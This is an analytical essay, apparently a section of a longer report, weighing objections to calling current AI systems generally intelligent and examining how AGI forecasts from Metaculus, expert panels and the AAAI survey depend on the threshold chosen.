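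Chen and colleagues respond that people also have false memories and fall for illusions, and often state their mistakes confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can at least say roughly where their own knowledge is weak. An AI system that could do this would save its users a lot of checking. Suppose two assistants each get 90 out of 100 questions right, and one marks 15 answers as doubtful, including all ten errors. Its user has to check only those 15, while the other assistant's user has to check all 100.

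However, excluding systems for being unreliable would also exclude three-year-olds, who confidently make things up. Few people would say that three-year-olds lack general intelligence. Crows would fail nearly every test written for humans. Human abilities are also uneven by other species' standards. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can control eight arms independently, as an octopus does.

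Unreliability reduces the range of tasks a system can handle to a given standard. A model that can do a thousand kinds of task half the time, but only a hundred of them dependably, is much less general when mistakes have serious consequences. That is a good reason to give it a lower rating, but not to classify it as a narrow system like a calculator.

### Learning that does not last

Musser also mentions that, once trained, current models do not keep learning as people do. General intelligence includes coping with unforeseen situations, which often takes weeks of accumulated experience.

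David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies by comparing language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which can cause severe amnesia. He doubts that such memory deficits rule out general intelligence. These patients can still use much of what they learned earlier, as a model can use what it learned in training.

Another reply is that a model can write notes. This works well for facts and short instructions, but notes take up space in the model's input. Suppose the model can read a million words at once, and its job produces 10,000 words a day worth remembering. After 100 working days the input is full, and the model has to summarise or leave things out. Some skills are also hard to write down. A developer can retrain the model on its records, but then the lasting learning comes from the outer process of training.

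Requiring lasting learning, unlike requiring reliability, excludes hardly any animals. Crows and octopuses learn throughout their lives, and so do much simpler creatures. Lasting learning therefore separates current models from every animal that people have suggested might be generally intelligent. Its absence makes models less general, because they can do a large class of tasks only with outside help. But the amnesia case shows that a system can have broad abilities without lasting learning, so its absence alone does not settle whether models count as general.

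### Inefficient learning

The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet or use vast amounts of computing power to answer the simplest query. He said it would be "much more compact than us" and would have read far less than we have.

Taken literally, Bach's standard excludes humans, because it requires a system to be more compact than a person. A fairer version would require only human efficiency. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. The philosopher Elisa Freschi, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks this suggests that a child recognises patterns while a model relies on sheer quantity.

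Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but learning speed still matters to generality. Over a 50-year career, someone who needs ten years for each skill can master five, while someone who needs one year can master 50. The fast learner can also respond to new demands much sooner.

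The reply is stronger if the slow learning happens before the system has to do anything. A model's training is slow and wasteful, but so was the evolution that prepared a child's brain to learn language. The finished system should be judged by how quickly it learns afterwards. The evidence on this has moved against Bach, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Its efficiency on other tasks is less clear. Even so, slow and wasteful training is a weak reason to deny that a system is general.

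### The creative spark

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does only what Goertzel could do alone, but faster. In Goertzel's view, it lacks a creative spark.

Goertzel is a specialist with decades of experience, so this is a demanding comparison. Most people have general intelligence even though they can't do anything in AI research that Goertzel couldn't do. If a creative spark means making discoveries that surprise experts, nearly all people and all crows lack it. If it means finding a new way to solve an everyday problem, Betty the crow showed it when she made a hook out of wire. But Astra plausibly showed it too when it wrote its own route-finder and prediction-checker while playing games it had never seen.

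Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a more careful version of the objection. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems mostly came from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, and they add that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. But the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem is famous, and many mathematicians have worked on it. According to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to it by one of its internal models in September 2026.

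The proposed proof may rely heavily on recombination, but so does most human mathematics. Unless someone can say how to distinguish a spark from a very good search, this objection holds systems to a standard of exceptional performance that people do not have to meet to be generally intelligent.

### Test scores mistaken for intelligence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly object that Chen and colleagues confuse success on tests with intelligence. A test isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers have strong financial reasons to train on the test or very similar material. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges.

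They add that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964, researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

The pigeon experiment is a good warning, but the birds did have an ability that extended to new photographs. Researchers lacked evidence that it went any further, which more varied tests could have provided. Behaviour can also reveal something about what is inside a system. If an agent achieves a wide enough range of long-term goals, its choices must contain a fairly accurate model of its world, though the theorem that proves this does not guarantee it for agents that care only about the next moment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that behavioural similarity alone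 gives "no insight" into whether a system has the underlying abilities.

Their position is also hard to reconcile with the Legg-Hutter definition, which they appeal to as the original standard. That definition measures only how well an agent achieves its goals, so two agents that did equally well by entirely different means would get the same score.

They also cite economic evidence, including an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because adoption takes time and depends on costs, laws and habits. Humans were generally intelligent for hundreds of thousands of years before their economies grew much.

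The argument does succeed against anyone who infers general intelligence from a list of high scores. Teachers have the same problem with students who have memorised past papers, and researchers have it with animals that have learned to pass one test. The sensible response is to set unfamiliar tasks. Failure on those tasks would count against generality, but the mere possibility that the high scores have a shallow explanation does not.

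### A known mechanism

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so intelligence is the only available explanation. Language models, however, were designed by engineers and are known to work by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what models do without adding intelligence. On this view, showing that a machine had general intelligence would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully account for.

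An ordinary explanation can remove the need for a grander one. If a horse that seems to do arithmetic turns out to be watching its trainer's face, there is no longer any reason to think it can add. But that explanation also predicts that the horse will fail when it can't see the trainer. The explanation that a model predicts the next token makes no comparable prediction about which problems the model will fail to solve.

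The phrase describes what the outer process, training, rewards. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but that doesn't explain how a crow bends a wire or show whether it understands what it is doing. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says in Johnson's article that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

Vannacci's ground for exclusion is the weakest, because even a complete account of a system's mechanism would not show that the system lacks intelligence. Two descriptions of the same thing can both be true. The movement of electrons fully explains what a calculator does, and the calculator is still adding. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action by the activity of neurons, Vannacci's test would imply that people had stopped being intelligent, or never had been. No machine could ever pass the test either, since a machine's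 mechanism determines its behaviour, yet Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle.

### Goals and bodies

Another objection is that language models, unlike nearly all animals, do not form independent goals or act unprompted. Chen and colleagues accept this but deny that intelligence requires either ability. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers, but only when people ask. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that Chen and colleagues simply assume otherwise when they make the oracle comparison.

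Conner's criticism of the argument is fair, but the requirement should be split into adapting goals to the situation and having an ultimate purpose of one's own. An agent that is told to fix a program and then sets itself a series of smaller goals meets the first requirement but not the second. Obeying orders does not make a soldier less intelligent, and it is similarly hard to see why lacking its own ultimate purpose would narrow the range of problems an agent can solve.

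Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. They point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and to an imaginary alien that talks to us by radio. Daniel Story, also on Daily Nous, points out that this conflicts with their own definition of general intelligence, which is based on what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those cognitive tasks, a system that can't do it falls short. A system without a body can still be broad, but it has an obvious gap, which includes much of what crows and octopuses are good at.

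### The view that nothing is general

Goldfeder and colleagues go further and argue that humans aren't general either. They say it is circular to define generality by what humans do and then offer humans as the best example of it. In their view, evolution shaped us for survival in the physical world, and we can't see our own limits. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so they argue that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

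Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

That reply works only if "enough" can mean an extremely large amount. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions a second. A person could do the same calculation with a pencil, but at one position a minute, it would take 19 years to do what the program does in one second. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly points out that Alan Turing's universal machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly. If intelligence includes responding in time, he argues, imitation in principle is not enough. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that real limits on time and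 memory matter.

However, their own claim that humans can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions depends on an unhelpful way of counting tasks. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer based on 40 yes-or-no facts. Those facts have about a trillion combinations, and almost every possible rule assigns answers to them with no pattern. Learning such a rule would require memorising about a trillion answers. Humans would fail to learn nearly all of these rules, but so would any other learner of limited size, and nothing in the world seems to follow them.

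The no-free-lunch theorems count problems the same way, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues cite them. Both arguments give equal weight to every possible problem, so patternless problems account for most of the total. The objection that real problems have structure therefore applies to both.

Chess and echolocation are better examples because they have plenty of structure and humans still do them badly. They show that human generality has limits, as any finite system's must. If "general" means unlimited, the word applies to nothing, so this definition can't support calling humans general while excluding language models. The debate about the models would then need another word for degrees of breadth. Chen and colleagues set this definition aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

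### The claims of September 2026

The argument became front-page news when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI. Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached it, but left users to decide. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*.

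On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived and mentioned that Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had said something similar in March. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that in August he had told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus had nonetheless called Astra a genuine advance in his first reaction, which gleem quotes on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had recently asked a model to move some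 old playlists to Spotify, and it needed three hours of supervision to do so. That model was GPT-5.6, though, so his experience is little evidence about Astra.

Halperin also suggests looking at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect. This is a sensible way to tell whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, but it doesn't test for general intelligence, since a system could be very broad and still too unreliable or expensive to transform it.

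Several critics stressed the speakers' financial interests, since Huang sells the chips and OpenAI sells the model. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, so that its revenue-sharing payments no longer end if it reaches AGI. But the change removed a reason for OpenAI to declare AGI early, because doing so under the old contract could have ended those payments. A financial interest makes someone's word less reliable, but it doesn't make their arguments any worse. In September, however, the speakers offered hardly any argument. AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold.

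### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, and the accusation has some historical basis. Musser recalls that after programs beat people at chess and Go, the field kept redrawing the boundary between human and machine. Chen and colleagues complain of "hypotheses that retreat before each new success", which always predict failure just beyond what AI has already done.

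But changing a test is not always cheating. Many people once thought that excellent chess required general intelligence, until narrow programs played it that well. That showed chess was a bad test, so it made sense to stop using it. Critics move the goalposts only if they say some achievement would be enough and then refuse to accept it. By that standard, ARC Prize has a good defence, because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

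Forrester makes this charge against Marcus in particular. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, but he responded to Huang with a list of ten tasks from a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester thinks several of them would require something closer to superintelligence than AGI.

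The charge is half right. The bet dates from the end of 2024, before the definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder test in response to Astra. AGI Society also notes that the two bettors treat success on eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, so they at least specified in advance what would count. But laughing at the right moments is a much fairer test than writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Failing the screenplay task therefore shows little about whether a system is as general as an ordinary person.

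Critics make the opposite charge, that people who call current systems general have lowered the standard until those systems meet it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that others have weakened this to good test scores or economic usefulness. The description of *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode about Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, likewise accuses them of "moving goalposts".

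It is harder to prove than it seems that the standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has shifted, because the term never had a single definition. Its first published use, in 1997, required a system to rival the human brain, while a later and independent use required the ability to learn varied tasks, but not at a human level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use the term in a sense close to the second. They can also reasonably complain that the standard has risen, since Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

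The charge of lowering the bar fits OpenAI much better, because the company's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman did not say that Astra met this standard, and according to Tech Trenches the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economic work. In March, Huang had described AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, which no AI is known to have done on its own, but he did not mention this definition in September.

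## Where surveys and forecasting questions set the threshold

The date someone forecasts for AGI depends partly on whether they count broad but limited systems. Two people who expect the same progress in AI can give dates decades apart if one sets a lower threshold than the other.

### Four tests for weakly general AI

The best-known low threshold comes from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteers. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system to pass four tests:

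1. A Turing test hard enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people.
2. A score of at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the system must work out what "it" refers to.
3. A mathematics score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, that beats 75% of students. The system has to work from images of the exam pages.
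4. Learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single system must pass all four tests. It must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game. This rules out four separate programs joined together. The question describes the tests as easy for a typical college-educated person.

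In February 2026, the academic Ethan Mollick argued that models had already met three of the four criteria. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. He cited a different model for each test, but newer models can presumably do everything earlier ones could.

The details are less certain. The SAT criterion, as usually quoted, allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more, but outsiders can't check. The post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weakness can keep probing it. GPT-4.5 usually fooled the judges in the test that Johnson describes, but more determined judges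 might have identified it as a machine.

Montezuma's Revenge is the main reason the question is still open. One user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet against *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of this game and the requirement for a unified system. The best current models may well be able to pass, given how quickly GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games. But Metaculus asks when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" such a system, so an untested ability doesn't count. AI companies have little commercial reason to arrange an old-fashioned chatbot contest or test a model on a 1980s video game, so the forecast date depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests.

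### The stricter question

Metaculus also asks about the first general AI system, without the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies Metaculus's criteria, says that "at least some humans" can complete each task, whereas the weak version uses tasks that a typical graduate can complete easily. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to be adversarial. It also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a detailed model car from written instructions, and high scores on tests of knowledge and programming.

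Metaculus listed these forecasts in both July and October 2026:

| Question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

The medians are 38 months apart. Because both come from the same community at the same time, different criteria probably explain most of the gap. But by October, the September 2026 date had passed with the question still open, so many of the predictions were probably out of date.

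A third forecast doesn't fit easily with these two. Metaculus users expect superintelligent AI to follow weak AGI after a median of 28 months. Counting from the median date for weak AGI, that would be around January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up this way, and only 357 people answered the third question. A superintelligent system could also fail to meet the general AI question's criteria, for instance because it can't control a robot. But forecasters may simply have different systems in mind for different questions.

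Even identical criteria can produce different dates if sites summarise their forecasts differently. Manifold's copy of the general question gives an expected date of 2036, compared with Metaculus's 2030. Manifold's figure is an average, so a small chance of a very late date can raise it a lot. If nine people predict 2030 and one predicts 2090, the median is 2030 but the average is 2036.

### How the weak date moved

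In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was around 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it later fell to January 2026, and at one point it was October 2025. Both dates passed with the question still unresolved.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
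| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | January 2026 to May 2030 |
| By June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

In the 67 days between the first two forecasts, the median on Metaculus moved back by 68 days, even though OpenAI released GPT-5 during that time. A date can move back like this without any bad news about the technology. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance each year that someone will announce a system that passes, the median is always about two years away, so each year without an announcement pushes it back by a year.

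The next change was larger. In less than ten months, the Metaculus median moved another 14 months later, reaching its new date by June 2026, while models were improving quickly on most other tests. Forecasters had most likely come to doubt that anyone would soon run the remaining tests, or that the results would meet the question's detailed criteria. The median then moved more than nine months earlier, perhaps because of the new models that summer. The movements since 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI was improving. The median's fall of about 25 years in the period after 2020 is much too large to explain in this way, and must mostly reflect a change in forecasters' views about AI.

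### Dates from expert surveys

Definitions appear to have a much larger effect in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability.

That explanation is doubtful, because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, since jobs are made up of tasks. Much of the 69-year gap therefore seems to come from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation", not from a higher threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures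 Model* (2025) reports, for example, that researchers' answers depended on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. It concludes that most experts probably haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel in April and May 2026, sets a demanding threshold for AGI. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. By contrast, Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, reissued as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required only a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

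The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panellists don't agree by 2100. Including it moves the experts' date for even odds to about 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a 62.5% chance in the cases where they do agree (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), and 62.5% is halfway between the estimates for 2050 and 2065.

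The experts' date of 2050 is 20 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI. The panel's stricter standard for professional work may explain part of the gap, but its definition also leaves out robotics, which the Metaculus question includes. The two groups also consist of different people, so the dates alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the definition.

An example shows how researchers could separate the two. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that AI can do 60% of office tasks to a professional standard in 2026. Ana expects this share to rise by 5 percentage points a year, and Ben expects 2.

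| | AGI means 70% of tasks | AGI means 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2032 |
| Ben | 2031 | 2041 |

Unclear definitions can hide real disagreements as well as create false ones. If Ana and Ben each use a personal definition, Ana might say 2032 and Ben 2031, and they would appear to agree. Asking both of them about both thresholds shows that switching definitions changes Ana's date by four years and Ben's by ten, and that they disagree about progress under either definition.

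A forecast of AGI that doesn't define the term is almost impossible to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), makes this criticism of the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The report's last prediction for the coming year is just "AGI 2027". The report marked its previous ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Its policy is to judge a prediction on all its conditions, not just the easiest, but the AGI prediction has none.

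Recent forecasts with clear criteria have mostly been too cautious. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, while AI experts did somewhat better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not a strong one, because the panel's threshold covers every non-physical occupation, and progress on software may be a poor guide to progress in the slowest of them.

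### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey that comes closest to asking whether present methods are enough. In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

AAAI (2025) received answers from 475 people. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Only 31% chose AI with a physical body, for instance, so the 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Researchers at the companies doing the scaling were probably a small minority. They knew more about unreleased models, but also had a financial interest in a favourable answer.

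The question as reported doesn't define AGI, and the field has no agreed definition, so respondents had to supply their own. Two people who agreed about what scaling would achieve could give opposite answers if one took AGI to mean a system that matches an average adult and the other took it to mean one that outperforms every expert. "Current AI approaches" is also vague. Companies had only recently begun to train language models heavily by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The gains since then are evidence against the majority view if this counts as scaling an existing approach, but partly evidence for it if this counts as a new approach.

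News reports made the result sound more definite than it was. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* presented the result as showing that the field was pursuing AGI in the wrong way, but an approach can be necessary without being sufficient. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the question to large language models.

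The mood of early 2025 may also have strongly influenced respondents' answers. Some told Live Science that benchmark scores were levelling off and that the rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. GPT-5 came out five months later, and scores on many tests have risen steeply since.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to organise the report, gave Live Science a reason that depends less on timing. He argued that current methods train large circuits that process an input in a single pass, and that such circuits represent concepts badly. They have to be enormous, need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. Uneven results on office work fit this argument. But it applies less well to the systems of late 2026, because a model that writes out intermediate steps, keeps notes and runs its own programs is not limited to a single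 pass.

About 62% of the respondents who answered thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. That estimate now looks too high, since systems built around neural networks have solved famous mathematical problems, although some of these systems rely on symbolic tools such as proof checkers. Thirty-five percent agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to AI with a physical body.

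Nobody seems to have repeated the AAAI question since. The 2026 expert panel gave dates for AGI, but forecasters can give a date without saying which methods they expect to produce it. Someone who answers 2035 may expect present training methods to be enough, or may expect someone to invent a new method before then. A more useful survey would define AGI and ask how likely it is to be reached with existing training methods and more computation, then ask the same about new methods.

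Even that survey would only measure what people believe. Experts cannot directly observe whether an optimisation process can produce general intelligence, so their answers are only as reliable as the theorems, biology and experiments they are based on. Treating those answers as further evidence would count some of the same facts twice.

The AAAI question is also narrower than whether selection-like optimisation can produce general intelligence. Scaling current approaches is one form of such optimisation, and evolving new architectures or learning rules is another. A researcher who thinks language models need a different kind of memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect an automated search to find that kind of memory.
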